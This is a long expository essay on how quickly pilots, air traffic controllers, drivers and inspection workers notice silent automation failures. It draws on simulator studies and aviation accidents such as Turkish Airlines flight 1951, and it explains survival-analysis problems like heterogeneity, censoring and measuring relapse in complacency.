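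No such gauge showed the ice. The ice made the nose rise, and a pilot flying by hand had to keep correcting for this. The autopilot made the correction itself, so the main clue was the control column moving slowly forward. After 92 seconds the column could go no further and the aircraft was close to stalling. The average delay was 78 seconds on autopilot and 70 by hand, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

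Every pilot detected the ice, but eight on autopilot and two flying by hand noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, so the detection rate overstates how well the pilots were monitoring. Without the stall, those ten would have taken longer to notice, though how much longer is unknown. Because the stall cut short more of the delays on autopilot, the eight-second difference probably understates how much the autopilot delayed detection.

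Touching the controls seems to have helped pilots notice the problem sooner. Van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, an earlier account of the experiment, reports a median detection delay of 69 seconds for the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column during the icing flight on autopilot. The median for the other seven was 92 seconds, and only one of them noticed before the stall. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more vigilant ones may have chosen the column. But the column was almost the only thing that moved, so touch itself plausibly made the difference. Some newer aircraft, including the Airbus A320 that de Boer and colleagues used for their auto-throttle experiment, lack this cue because their controls do not move with the autopilot's inputs.

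Two accidents described by van den Eijkel followed this pattern. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The crew noticed the engine problem, but not how much the autopilot was compensating to keep the wings level. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. In 2021 the left thrust lever of a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 moved back while the right one stayed at climb power. The autopilot could not hold the right turn, and the aircraft slowly rolled left until an alert sounded. The control column was turned fully to the right, which may have convinced the crew they were banking too far right. The pilot steered further left, and everyone on board died.

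### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam with its autopilot and auto-throttle on. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet, and the auto-throttle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. This happened at around 2,000 feet, according to an early warning from the Board (2009). The crew did not add thrust until the aircraft was just below 500 feet, when the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off.

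At a typical descent rate of 700 to 1,000 feet per minute, the 1,500 feet in between would take roughly one and a half to two minutes. The crew had clear evidence of a problem for only part of that time. As the Aviation Safety Network explains, they had to join the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, from above. An aircraft doing this needs little thrust, so the low thrust concealed the change in the auto-throttle's mode. The evidence became much stronger later, as the airspeed kept falling and the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide slope. Lacagnina (2010), summarising the final report, writes that the three pilots did not heed the loss of speed until the stick shaker activated, and then applied full thrust too late. Nine people died in the crash.

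Albright notes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that the same fault had occurred on two flights of this aircraft in the previous 48 hours. Both crews noticed the unexpected mode, the falling airspeed and the raised nose, and disconnected the auto-throttle. Investigators reconstructed the third flight in detail because it crashed. Accident reports are therefore a poor guide to the typical delay, but they do show how long a delay can become in a real cockpit with several pilots.

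The same caution applies to the accidents Silva and Hansman (2015) analysed in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*. They define divergence as a consequential mismatch between what the operator assumes the system is doing and what it is actually doing. Eight of the eleven accidents involved confusion about the mode of an auto-throttle. For these eight, they placed four moments on a timeline: divergence, convergence (when the crew's understanding matched reality again), recovery and impact. On flight 1951, divergence began when the auto-throttle stopped holding the speed the crew expected. Measuring from that moment, rather than from the first altimeter error, excludes any period before the faulty altimeter affected the thrust. The timeline also separates the time the crew needed to understand the problem from the time they had left to fix it.

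### Failures on a screen

Air traffic controllers and process operators often have no physical sensation to alert them to a failure, so they have to notice that something on a display is wrong or missing. Their chances of noticing may depend on how long they have been watching. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor an automated system that failed only once. Participants caught the failure more often when it occurred in the first 10 minutes of the session than in the last 10.

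A survival function for detection delay usually measures time from the failure, without accounting for how long the operator had been on duty. If Molloy and Parasuraman's result holds for longer shifts, identical failures five minutes and five hours into a shift need separate curves. An experiment that puts every failure near the start would then underestimate detection delays over a full working day.

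How long a failure goes unnoticed also depends on whether the automation gives a wrong answer or none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared these two errors when a decision aid failed for the first time after working correctly. They associated wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. An operator who expects advice can notice when it is missing, but wrong advice may look just like the correct advice that came before it. If the automation normally gives no messages, however, the operator can't detect a failure from their absence.

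Students faced this second kind of silence in an air traffic simulation in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025). The 204 students had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft come too close together. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to judge which pairs would conflict. Both systems missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

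When the automation missed a conflict, students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than students who normally judged highlighted pairs. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved. Judging highlighted pairs may have kept the faster students in the habit of looking for conflicts, but they also intervened more often when there was no conflict, so part of their speed may have come from a greater readiness to act. The 12.1-second difference excludes conflicts that a student never resolved, because those had no response time.

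Students did not miss more conflicts when they trusted the automation more. When a student's trust was one point above that student's own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed were about 1.4 times as high. An earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues found that rising trust slowed responses, but this study did not replicate that result. Students did miss more conflicts when their workload and fatigue were higher. Students who trust the automation because they have learned where it fails may be better prepared than those who distrust it without knowing why.

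About 85% of the variation in the students' response times was between failures met by the same student, and only 15% was between students, so the slow responses did not come mainly from a fixed group of slow people. Some conflicts may have been harder to see than others, and a student's attention may have varied from one to the next. Detecting this variation within students requires more than one failure per operator, and each student in this experiment met six.

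Adding another automated aid does not necessarily shorten the delay. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined the two types of air traffic aid in combination. It concludes that a simpler aid could help if it keeps working when the main automation fails, but could do harm if it fails at the same time. An operator who sees no highlight may assume that the main system has dealt with everything, so two aids that depend on the same faulty data could be worse than one.

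### Drivers who expected a failure

The shortest delays come from a driving experiment at the University of Leeds. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019), 30 drivers used simulated automation that steered and controlled speed on a motorway. It failed 12 times for each driver. No warning sounded, but the dashboard showed that the automation was off, and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, which moved the car very slightly sideways. Drivers took over after all 360 failures.

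Drivers took about 1.5 seconds on average when they only had to watch the road and read out words on signs, and about 2.2 when they also had to search for arrows on a touchscreen. (The paper's text appears to swap these two averages, since it also says that the arrow task made drivers slower.) Drivers also became faster with practice, from 2.2 seconds at the first of three similar failures to 1.6 at the third.

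The instructions told these drivers that the automation would fail and that they should take over as soon as they noticed. They responded faster than drivers in a review of 93 other take-over studies, and Louw and colleagues suggest this may be because they were anticipating the failures. On a real road, a driver might go months without one. Louw and colleagues illustrate the danger of distraction with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a show on a phone. The Leeds result shows that alert drivers can perceive a very faint cue, but we can infer little from it about how long an unsuspecting driver would take to notice a failure.

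Even when drivers reacted quickly, the car sometimes left its lane. Drivers reacted after 1.5 seconds on bends and 2.4 on straight sections, probably because a car that stops following a bend is easier to notice. Yet 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on bends, partly because a car that goes straight on at a bend moves off course quickly, while on a straight road it would hardly drift in the same time. At 70 miles per hour, on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car is about 1.1 metres off course after 1.5 seconds and 1.8 metres after 1.9 seconds, when its centre is roughly at the edge of a motorway lane. The average driver would still react in time, but one who is half a second slower would not.

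### Gradual loss of reliability

An aid can also become less reliable without any obvious failure. In the phone-inspection experiment that Tan and colleagues reanalysed, the 60 participants checked the aid's individual answers, so they could see its mistakes. They also had to detect that mistakes had become more common. If an aid drops from 90% to 85% reliability, it makes about one extra mistake in 20 trials, which nobody could tell from bad luck.

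Tan and colleagues estimated how large a loss of reliability gave participants a 50% chance of having reported a failure.

| Trials watched | Loss needed, starting from 75% reliability | Loss needed, starting from 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points (extrapolated) | 15.7 points (extrapolated) |
| 40 | 10.1 points (extrapolated) | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
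| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

Thresholds above 10 points, the largest loss tested, are extrapolations. The difference between the two starting levels became statistically clear only from trial 80.

At trial 100, the threshold was lower for the aid that started at 75%, but participants also made more false reports about it, so the lower threshold does not mean that they monitored it better. A typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a failure when that aid was unchanged and a 68% chance after a 5-point loss. For the aid that started at 90%, the chances were 9% and 55%. This larger difference means that participants were better at telling a worse aid from an unchanged one when it had started at 90%, although they needed more evidence before they reported a failure.

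Participants also differed widely in how readily they reported failures. Suppose the aid drops from 90% to 85%. According to the model's coefficients, a participant who is one standard deviation readier to report than average has an 89% chance of reporting a failure by trial 100, compared with 16% for a participant one standard deviation below average. But if nothing has changed, the readier participant has a 39% chance of a false report, compared with about 1% for the other. An employer who chose the quickest detectors would therefore also be choosing people who often report failures that haven't happened.

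### Delays compared

The table lists the delays from the experiments. The delays end at different events in different experiments, such as a spoken remark, a steering movement or a button press, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Task | What the operator could perceive | Detection delay | Share never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving, Louw and colleagues | A slight sideways movement and a dashboard display, with failures expected | Averages of 1.5 to 2.4 s | 0 of 360 failures |
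| Violent roll in a light aircraft, Beringer and Harris | A roll of 12 to 15 degrees per second | Median 3.1 s to first response | None reported |
| Pitch sensor fault, Beringer and Harris, first study | The nose moving by 0.2 degrees per second | Average 17.7 s for pilots who disconnected straight away | 3 of 29 pilots |
| False attitude indicator, Beringer and Harris | A slow drift that contradicted other cues | Median 35 s, longest 263 s | None reported |
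| Gradual engine failure, van den Eijkel and colleagues | A gauge, the airspeed and the aircraft's motion | Median 20.5 s on autopilot, 21 s by hand | 0 of 20 pilots |
| Ice, van den Eijkel and colleagues | The control column moving, or the need to correct by hand | Median 79.5 s on autopilot, 74 s by hand | 0 of 20 pilots, but 8 on autopilot and 2 by hand noticed only at the stall |
| Air traffic conflicts, Griffiths and colleagues | Converging aircraft on a map | 12.1 s longer if the automation normally resolved conflicts than if it highlighted them | No significant difference between the two systems |
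| Inspection aid falling from 75% to 70%, Tan and colleagues | About 5 extra mistakes in 100 trials | Median about 72 trials | 32% unreported at trial 100 (model estimate) |
| Inspection aid falling from 90% to 85%, Tan and colleagues | About 5 extra mistakes in 100 trials | Median about 91 trials | 45% unreported at trial 100 (model estimate) |

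## What can a fitted duration distribution show about persistence?

A fitted distribution can summarise the delays in one task, compare groups of operators and estimate how many operators will still be unaware when time runs out. On its own, it can't show that operators get stuck, why they are slow or whether they will become biased again.

Suppose a log-logistic curve with a median of 40 seconds and b = 2 fits the delays in an auto-throttle experiment, and the aircraft becomes hard to save after 90 seconds. Under this curve, the delay would exceed 90 seconds in about 16% of failures. An airline can use this figure without knowing what caused the delays. If the experiment produced plenty of delays on both sides of 90 seconds, counting the late ones would give a similar answer, so the choice of curve would hardly matter.

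A fitted model can also describe how much responses vary around the average. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), drivers supervised a simulated car that steered itself round a bend. When the steering drifted off without warning, they took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. According to the fitted coefficients, when a failure would have taken the car off the road in 4.7 seconds, drivers took over with about 2.0 seconds to spare on average. The standard deviation was about 30% of that average, so in roughly one takeover in six the driver would have had less than 1.4 seconds to spare.

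Researchers can compare groups by testing whether training multiplies every delay by the same factor. *Protocol*, the plan for a trial of simulation training for emergency dispatchers, does this with a log-logistic model of the time until a dispatcher starts giving a caller resuscitation instructions. If the factor were 0.8, trained dispatchers would take 80% as long to start as untrained ones, on both easy and hard calls.

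A curve fitted to one task does not transfer to another. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how long drivers take to resume control from automation, found that the average ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies.

### Do operators get stuck?

A group's hazard can fall with time even if nobody in the group changes, so a falling hazard doesn't show that a failure becomes harder for an operator to notice the longer they have missed it. Suppose half of all operators notice a failure at a constant rate of 10% per second and the other half at a constant 1% per second. The faster operators tend to notice first, so the slower ones make up a growing share of those who haven't noticed yet, and the group's hazard falls.

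| Time since the failure | Quick operators still unaware | Slow operators still unaware | Quick operators as a share of those unaware | Group hazard per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 s | 37% | 90% | 29% | 3.6% |
| 30 s | 5% | 74% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 60 s | 0.2% | 55% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The group's hazard of noticing the failure falls by four fifths within a minute because the quick operators notice it and leave the unaware group. A slow operator who has missed the failure for a minute is as likely to notice it in the next second as at the start.

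*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Each of them may gradually reform, or some may have reformed before release while the others reoffend at a constant, higher rate and soon drop out of the group. Vaupel and Yashin warn that policies based on the group's pattern can fail if they depend on how individuals respond. For example, if operators become fixated on a wrong idea of what the automation is doing, an airline might train them to stop and look afresh after 30 seconds. But in the table's example, a fresh look would help no more at 30 seconds than at the start, and the airline would do better to find out why half its operators are slow.

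Measuring one delay per operator cannot show which explanation is right, however many operators are tested. A group of identical operators whose individual hazard falls from 5.5% to 1.0% per second, as in the last column of the table, would have the same survival function as the mixed group. An experiment with one failure per operator would therefore produce the same curve in both cases.

Economists have studied this problem for decades, because people who have been unemployed for a long time are less likely to find a job in the next week than people who have just lost one. *The Composition of Wage Differentials between Migrants and Natives* (2013) shows how a fitted curve can mislead. A Weibull model of unemployment durations suggested that the hazard changed with time, but the change was no longer statistically detectable when the model allowed for unobserved differences between workers.

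Adding a term for such differences does not reliably fix the problem if each person contributes only one duration. *The Informativeness of Estimation Moments* (2019) says it is well known that duration data poorly distinguish hidden differences between people from real changes in each person's hazard. The estimate then depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions about how people differ.

Two durations per person give much more information than one. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2023), in *Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model*, analysed Austrian records of more than a million workers who had been out of work at least twice. The group's hazard of finding a job peaked at around 10 weeks and then fell steeply. After adjustment for the changing mix of workers, the average individual hazard rose until about 20 weeks and then fell much less. The changing mix alone lowered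 the group hazard by about 65% over the first half year. When a distribution whose hazard rises and then falls, such as the log-logistic, is fitted to a group, it can therefore greatly exaggerate how much each individual's hazard falls.

Suppose each operator in the table's example faces two failures and doesn't change in between. Of the operators who take more than 30 seconds to catch the first failure, 70% will take more than 30 seconds to catch the second, compared with 20% of those who catch the first within 30 seconds. If all the operators were identical and their individual hazards fell, the figure would be 40% in both groups.

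However, operators usually become more careful after a failure, and their attention also varies from one failure to the next. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, about 61% of the predicted variation was between responses by the same driver, and about 35% was between drivers. If an operator happens to be alert during one failure and distracted during the next, that variation also makes the group hazard fall, but comparing the operator's two delays won't reveal it.

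In *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, Bhagia (2023) studied the problem with one duration per person by comparing American workers given more than two months' notice of a layoff with similar workers given one to two months. Those with longer notice were 7 percentage points more likely to find work within the first 12 weeks, many of them by going straight to a new job. After that, the longer-notice workers who were still unemployed were less likely to find work than the remaining workers with shorter notice. Bhagia's explanation is that longer notice had removed more of the employable workers from the group early.

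An experimenter could do the same with a brief cue, such as a faint sound that doubles every operator's chance of noticing during the first 10 seconds. In the table's example, the hazard just after the cue ends would be 2.3% per second for operators who received it and 3.6% for the others, because fewer quick operators would remain in the cue group. If all the operators were identical, both groups would have a hazard of 3.6%. This method also detects differences caused by temporary distraction. The experimenter must assign the cue at random, and the method assumes that the cue has no effect after the first 10 seconds. A sound that left operators suspicious for longer would hide the difference.

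A changing mix of operators can also distort comparisons of hazards between groups. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, describe an imaginary medical trial in which half the patients have a high risk of death and half a low one, and a treatment halves the risk for everyone. The ratio of the two groups' hazards starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 and later returns to 0.5. The treatment seems to wear off in the middle of the trial because it has kept more high-risk patients alive. By time 5, high-risk patients make up 27% of the survivors in the treated group, compared with 12% in the untreated group. An airline could make the same mistake and conclude that its training stops working partway through a failure, even though the training helps every pilot equally throughout. Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing the share of survivors at fixed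 times instead. For pilots, that could be the share still unaware of the failure after 30 and 90 seconds.

### Does the shape of the curve reveal the mechanism?

Several mechanisms produce much the same skewed curve, with many moderate delays and a few very long ones. In an evidence-accumulation model, an operator gathers noisy evidence that something is wrong and notices the failure when the total reaches a threshold. If the evidence grows at an average rate v and the threshold is A, the average delay is A/v, and noise makes some delays much longer. The delays then follow an inverse Gaussian distribution, which Alvarez and colleagues also used for each worker's time out of work.

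The hazard of an inverse Gaussian distribution starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines towards a constant, even if the operator's attention never changes. It is low at first because hardly anyone has had time to gather enough evidence. It declines later because those who are still unaware are mostly people whose accumulated evidence has stayed low by chance. Aalen's *Understanding the shape of the hazard rate* makes the general point that a hazard that rises and then falls need not reflect how any individual's risk develops.

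*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review that described evidence accumulation as the most promising explanation of how long drivers take to resume control. But different mechanisms within this family of models can fit equally well. Mole and colleagues describe work by Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers reacted more slowly when their cruise control silently stopped braking than when they were driving manually. One model reproduced this by making drivers gather evidence more slowly, which resembles inattention. Another made them ignore any approach to the car in front that they expected the automation to handle, which resembles a reasonable expectation that turned out to be wrong.

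Varying the failure is more informative than examining the shape of one curve. Mole and colleagues varied how quickly the car would leave the road. Each extra second before it did so would lengthen drivers' delay in responding by one second if they always waited until the same safety margin remained, and would not change the delay if they had a fixed reaction time. The estimated increase was about 0.64 seconds per extra second, which is consistent with drivers adding up small errors over time, so that a slight drift lasting several seconds has the same effect as a brief, large one.

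Small samples also make it hard to choose between distributions. Suppose the true distribution is log-logistic and the experiment yields 35 complete delays. The data would typically be only about 1.7 times as probable under the log-logistic as under the best-fitting lognormal (a likelihood ratio of 1.7 to 1), and the lognormal would often fit better by chance. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would typically require about 210 delays.

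The same 35 delays would typically favour the log-logistic over the best-fitting Weibull by about 160 to 1. A small experiment can therefore sometimes rule out a distribution, but it can't show that the better-fitting one is the true one. Researchers may also choose a distribution for convenience. *Predictors associated with HIV/AIDS patients dropout from antiretroviral therapy* notes that the log-logistic has a simpler formula than the lognormal, which makes incomplete durations easier to handle.

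### How much can 35 pilots reveal about the slowest?

With 35 pilots, the slowest tenth is three or four people. If four of the 35 take more than two minutes to notice a failure, the observed share is 11%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 27%.

Even if none of 35 randomly chosen pilots exceeds some limit, the share of all pilots who would exceed it can still be substantial. If that share is p, the chance that all 35 stay within the limit is (1 − p)^35. This chance is 5% when p is 8.2%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 pilots without a single late detection, and lowering it to one in 1,000 would take 2,995.

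A fitted curve gives a probability for any delay, however long, but beyond the longest observed delays that probability depends mainly on the chosen formula. The log-logistic and lognormal examples with a 40-second median would be hard to distinguish with only 35 delays, yet the log-logistic leaves more than twice as many failures uncaught after six minutes as the lognormal does.

Censoring makes the slowest operators even harder to study. A duration is censored when the trial ends first, so the experimenter knows only that it exceeded the time observed. Suppose the experimenter stops the simulator after 180 seconds, when 31 pilots have noticed the failure after an average of 50 seconds and four have not. Leaving out the four would underestimate the average delay at 50 seconds, and treating them as if they had noticed at 180 seconds would still underestimate it, at 65 seconds.

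The correct method uses what is known about each pilot. A pilot who noticed after 50 seconds contributes to the likelihood the probability of noticing at about that time, and a pilot who had not noticed by 180 seconds contributes S(180), the probability of a delay longer than 180 seconds. For an exponential distribution, the estimated detection rate is the number of detections divided by the total time observed. With 31 detections in 2,270 seconds, the rate is 1.4% per second, which implies an average delay of 73 seconds.

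Under an exponential distribution, the four remaining pilots would eventually have noticed the failure. In *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, Stainer, Scott–Brown and Tatler (2017) openly make the same kind of assumption. They asked students to find an object that kept disappearing and reappearing in one of up to nine photographs, stopped each trial after four and a half minutes, and assumed that participants would find every change given unlimited time. This is plausible for students who know that there is something to find, but a pilot who has no reason to suspect a failure may never look for one.

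To allow for this, researchers can add a share q of operators who would never notice:

S(t) = q + (1 − q) × S₀(t)

Here S₀(t) is the survival function of the operators who would notice eventually. The curve levels off at q instead of falling to zero. A log-logistic with a median of 40 seconds and b = 2 leaves 4.7% of failures uncaught at 180 seconds. So does a model in which 4.7% of operators would never notice and everyone else notices within three minutes. After ten minutes, the log-logistic leaves only 0.4% uncaught, while the second model still leaves 4.7%. A three-minute experiment with 35 pilots is unlikely to show which forecast is right.

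Operators who never notice a failure can also make the others seem less likely to notice it as time passes. In another example from Vaupel and Yashin, 95% of a population has a hazard that rises steadily, by 0.2 percentage points per unit of time, and the other 5% is immune. If the event is noticing a failure and time is measured in seconds, the group hazard peaks at about 6.4% per second after 44 seconds and falls to about 1% per second by 75 seconds, even though the hazard keeps rising for every operator who can notice the failure.

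The evidence-accumulation model can also produce operators who never notice. If the evidence tends to drift away from the threshold, perhaps because the operator keeps explaining it away, some operators will still reach the threshold by chance and the rest never will. The delays of those who notice have exactly the same distribution as if the evidence had drifted towards the threshold at the same speed. Even two completed delays per person aren't enough to determine the direction of the drift. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the share of durations that never end helps narrow the possibilities, but censoring widens them again.

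An operator who has not responded by the end of a trial may have noticed the failure. In the driving experiment by Mole and colleagues, about 14% of the analysed trials ended without a takeover. Some of the steering errors were so slight that the car would not have left the road before the trial ended. A driver could have noticed such an error and decided to wait.

### How much of the delay is bias?

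Even unbiased operators need time to see a weak signal, interpret it and respond. Mole and colleagues' drivers took longer to respond to gradual failures than to severe ones. The same people were supervising the same automation in both cases, so the delay probably doesn't reflect greater bias. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* also cites the conclusion that drivers respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies in manual driving.

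A manual control group shows how much of the delay would occur without automation. Suppose 40% of pilots on autopilot and 30% of pilots flying by hand are still unaware of the same failure after 30 seconds. The autopilot accounts for at most about 10 late detections per 100 failures, rather than 40. In van den Eijkel and colleagues' engine-failure test, the median delay was about the same in both conditions, so a distribution fitted only to the autopilot flights would have described a delay that the autopilot had hardly affected.

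Manual control is an imperfect comparison because automation also changes what operators can perceive and how much attention they have left for the instruments. A better test of bias keeps the automation and display the same and changes only the operator's experience. If pilots who have watched an auto-throttle work perfectly for ten hours take longer to notice its failure than pilots who have seen it fail occasionally, the evidence available to them can't explain the difference.

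### Complacency or complexity?

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker used four questions from their survey of airline pilots to compare two accounts of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency account emphasises excessive trust, while the account by Rankin, Woltjer and Field emphasises complexity and ambiguous information. They asked pilots how they had discovered their most recent automation surprise, whether it had reduced their trust, what had caused it and how often the same causes are involved in automation surprises in general.

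Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 (59%) reported no change in trust. Only 17 (9%) chose 4 or higher on a six-point scale where 6 meant much less trust. De Boer and Dekker consider this inconsistent with the complacency account, in which a single contradiction may considerably reduce trust. But "may" allows exceptions. About a quarter of the pilots named wrong manual input as a cause, and a pilot who made such an error has no reason to trust the automation less.

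Pilots blamed overtrust or complacency for 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%. De Boer and Dekker report that it was "only mentioned in 38 cases (12%)", but that percentage is a share of the 315 causes pilots gave, since they could name several for each surprise. Their figure of 63% for system malfunctions, by contrast, is a share of surprises. Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, which they present as support for the complexity account, received 19%. If that is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. But when pilots rated how often each cause is involved in general, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher, averaging 3.1 on a six-point scale compared with 2.9 for overtrust.

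De Boer and Dekker interpret most of the reported malfunctions as misunderstandings by the pilot, because certified aircraft systems rarely break. Without this interpretation, the most common answer would not favour either account. Pilots might also be reluctant to call themselves complacent, or might not know that they had been.

A defender of the complexity account can reply that explanations based on "complacency" are often circular. Investigators see that a pilot missed a failure, infer that the pilot was complacent, and then use complacency to explain the miss. The complacency account also assumes a standard for how much attention each instrument deserves, and nobody has agreed on one for a busy cockpit. De Boer and Dekker add that researchers have not established a strong link between poor monitoring and high self-reported trust.

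A defender of the complacency account can reply that the explanation need not be circular, because researchers can measure checking before the failure happens. Complexity also can't explain why people using the same display behave differently after different experiences. For instance, trainees in Bahner and colleagues' experiment made fewer omission errors if they had experienced missed alarms.

The two accounts are compatible, since poor feedback could allow complacency to go uncorrected. The survey is also a weak test of either account for long delays. De Boer and Hurts report in *Automation surprise* that pilots experience such surprises about three times a year, rarely with serious consequences. Briefly wondering why the aircraft is turning is different from missing a falling airspeed for two minutes.

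### Will the bias return?

The time an operator takes to notice a single automation failure contains no information about whether she later relapses. Suppose two operators each take 40 seconds to notice their first failure. One stops checking the automation after it makes a dozen correct diagnoses, and the other checks it for the rest of her career. A distribution fitted to their detection delays could not distinguish them.

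To estimate how often the bias returns, researchers need to keep observing operators after the first failure. The Austrian employment records show when a worker found a job, how long it lasted and how long the worker was then out of work. An experiment that ends when the pilot takes over the thrust lacks this later information, as would an employment record that ended on the first day of the new job.

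A study of relapse would also need to include operators who did not relapse. Analysing only those who missed a second failure would overestimate how quickly caution fades, just as studying only people who lost their new jobs would underestimate how long new jobs last.

### An experiment that could answer these questions

| Question | Design | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators get stuck? | Give each operator several failures, and give a random half of the operators a brief early cue | Compare each operator's delays with one another, and compare later hazards with and without the cue |
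| What is the mechanism? | Vary the strength of the evidence and the automation's past reliability separately | Test whether a model fitted to some conditions predicts the delays in others |
| How many operators are very slow? | Use hundreds of operators and continue well past the deadline | Include censored delays, allow for operators who never notice, and report the forecasts of every curve that fits |
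| How much of the delay is bias? | Add a manual group and groups with different experience of the same automation, and record what operators check | Compare the shares still unaware at fixed times |
| Does the bias return? | Give different groups their second failure after different numbers of correct events | Estimate the share who miss it after each number |

No single experiment is likely to do all of this well. In the example with quick and slow operators, testing about 30 people with two failures each would give a good chance of detecting lasting differences between operators, provided the first failure did not change how they monitored the automation. The early cue does not require that assumption, but detecting its effect as reliably would take roughly 1,200 people, and few researchers could recruit that many airline pilots.

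Researchers could use an inexpensive computer task to test whether individual hazards fall, then a smaller simulator study to measure typical delays in pilots. The result from the computer task might not hold in a cockpit, so the simulator study should include at least two failures per pilot. Records from real vehicles could supply far more cases, but when drivers intervene on their own, there is often no recorded warning from which to measure a delay. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* therefore measures the driver's first action relative to the moment the automation disengages, which leaves out how long the driver had been unaware of a problem.

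## How long do operators keep checking after a failure?

In one simulated control room, operators who had seen a diagnostic aid fail once were still checking its advice more thoroughly than other operators two hours and 20 correct diagnoses later. But by then they were almost as likely as the others to follow wrong advice. Operators can also be cautious only about the kind of failure they have seen.

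The evidence comes mainly from a series of experiments with engineering students at the Berlin Institute of Technology.

### Measuring how much operators check

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system. It regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A red alarm then comes on, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. In the most automated version, the operator only has to confirm the diagnosis and the aid arranges the repair, which takes a minute. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to control the faulty subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete.

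Operators test a diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which disappear after 10 seconds. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. Checking therefore competes with other work, as it would in a real control room.

Manzey and colleagues determined in advance which steps were needed to verify each diagnosis with certainty. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two control actions, because readings alone were not enough to tell the faults apart. An operator's verification score is the share of these steps that the operator takes between the alarm and the decision. Someone who opens three of four necessary readings before confirming a diagnosis scores 75%, and opening irrelevant readings does not raise the score.

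Some of the experiments used a longer list of relevant readings that also included useful but nonessential ones. Scores on the longer and shorter lists are not comparable.

### One failure followed by 20 correct diagnoses

Reichenbach and colleagues and Manzey and colleagues both describe the same experiment with 88 students. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave all 88 one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. All the students had practised diagnosing faults without the aid for about four hours and had passed a test on another day, so they knew how to check its diagnoses.

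Trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It rose over the next ten but never reached the level of students who had not seen the aid fail. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. But the students rated their trust only before each half-hour block and at the end of the session, so there was no rating after 20 correct diagnoses. The last rating before the second failure came after 15, and the next one came after the aid had failed again.

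Over four half-hour blocks, students who had met an early failure took 97.4% of the necessary checking steps, compared with 92.0% for the others. If a typical diagnosis needed three readings, students with the early failure would have skipped one or two of the 60 readings needed for 20 diagnoses, and the others about five. This difference did not measurably shrink over the two hours, even as trust recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues infer that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

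The experiment ended while the difference was still there, so the duration of the students' caution is censored, and we know only that it lasted at least two hours. The average also gives little information about individual students. A score of 97.4% could result from every student skipping an occasional reading, or from three of the 22 skipping about a fifth of the readings while the rest checked everything. Estimating a survival function for post-failure caution would require knowing when each student first accepted a diagnosis without a full check. Researchers could extract this from the click logs, but not from the published averages.

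Students with an early failure also made fewer errors at the final failure (2 of 44 students against 9 of 44). Reichenbach and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives p = 0.049, right at the usual threshold. The difference depends heavily on when the final failure came.

| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
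|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

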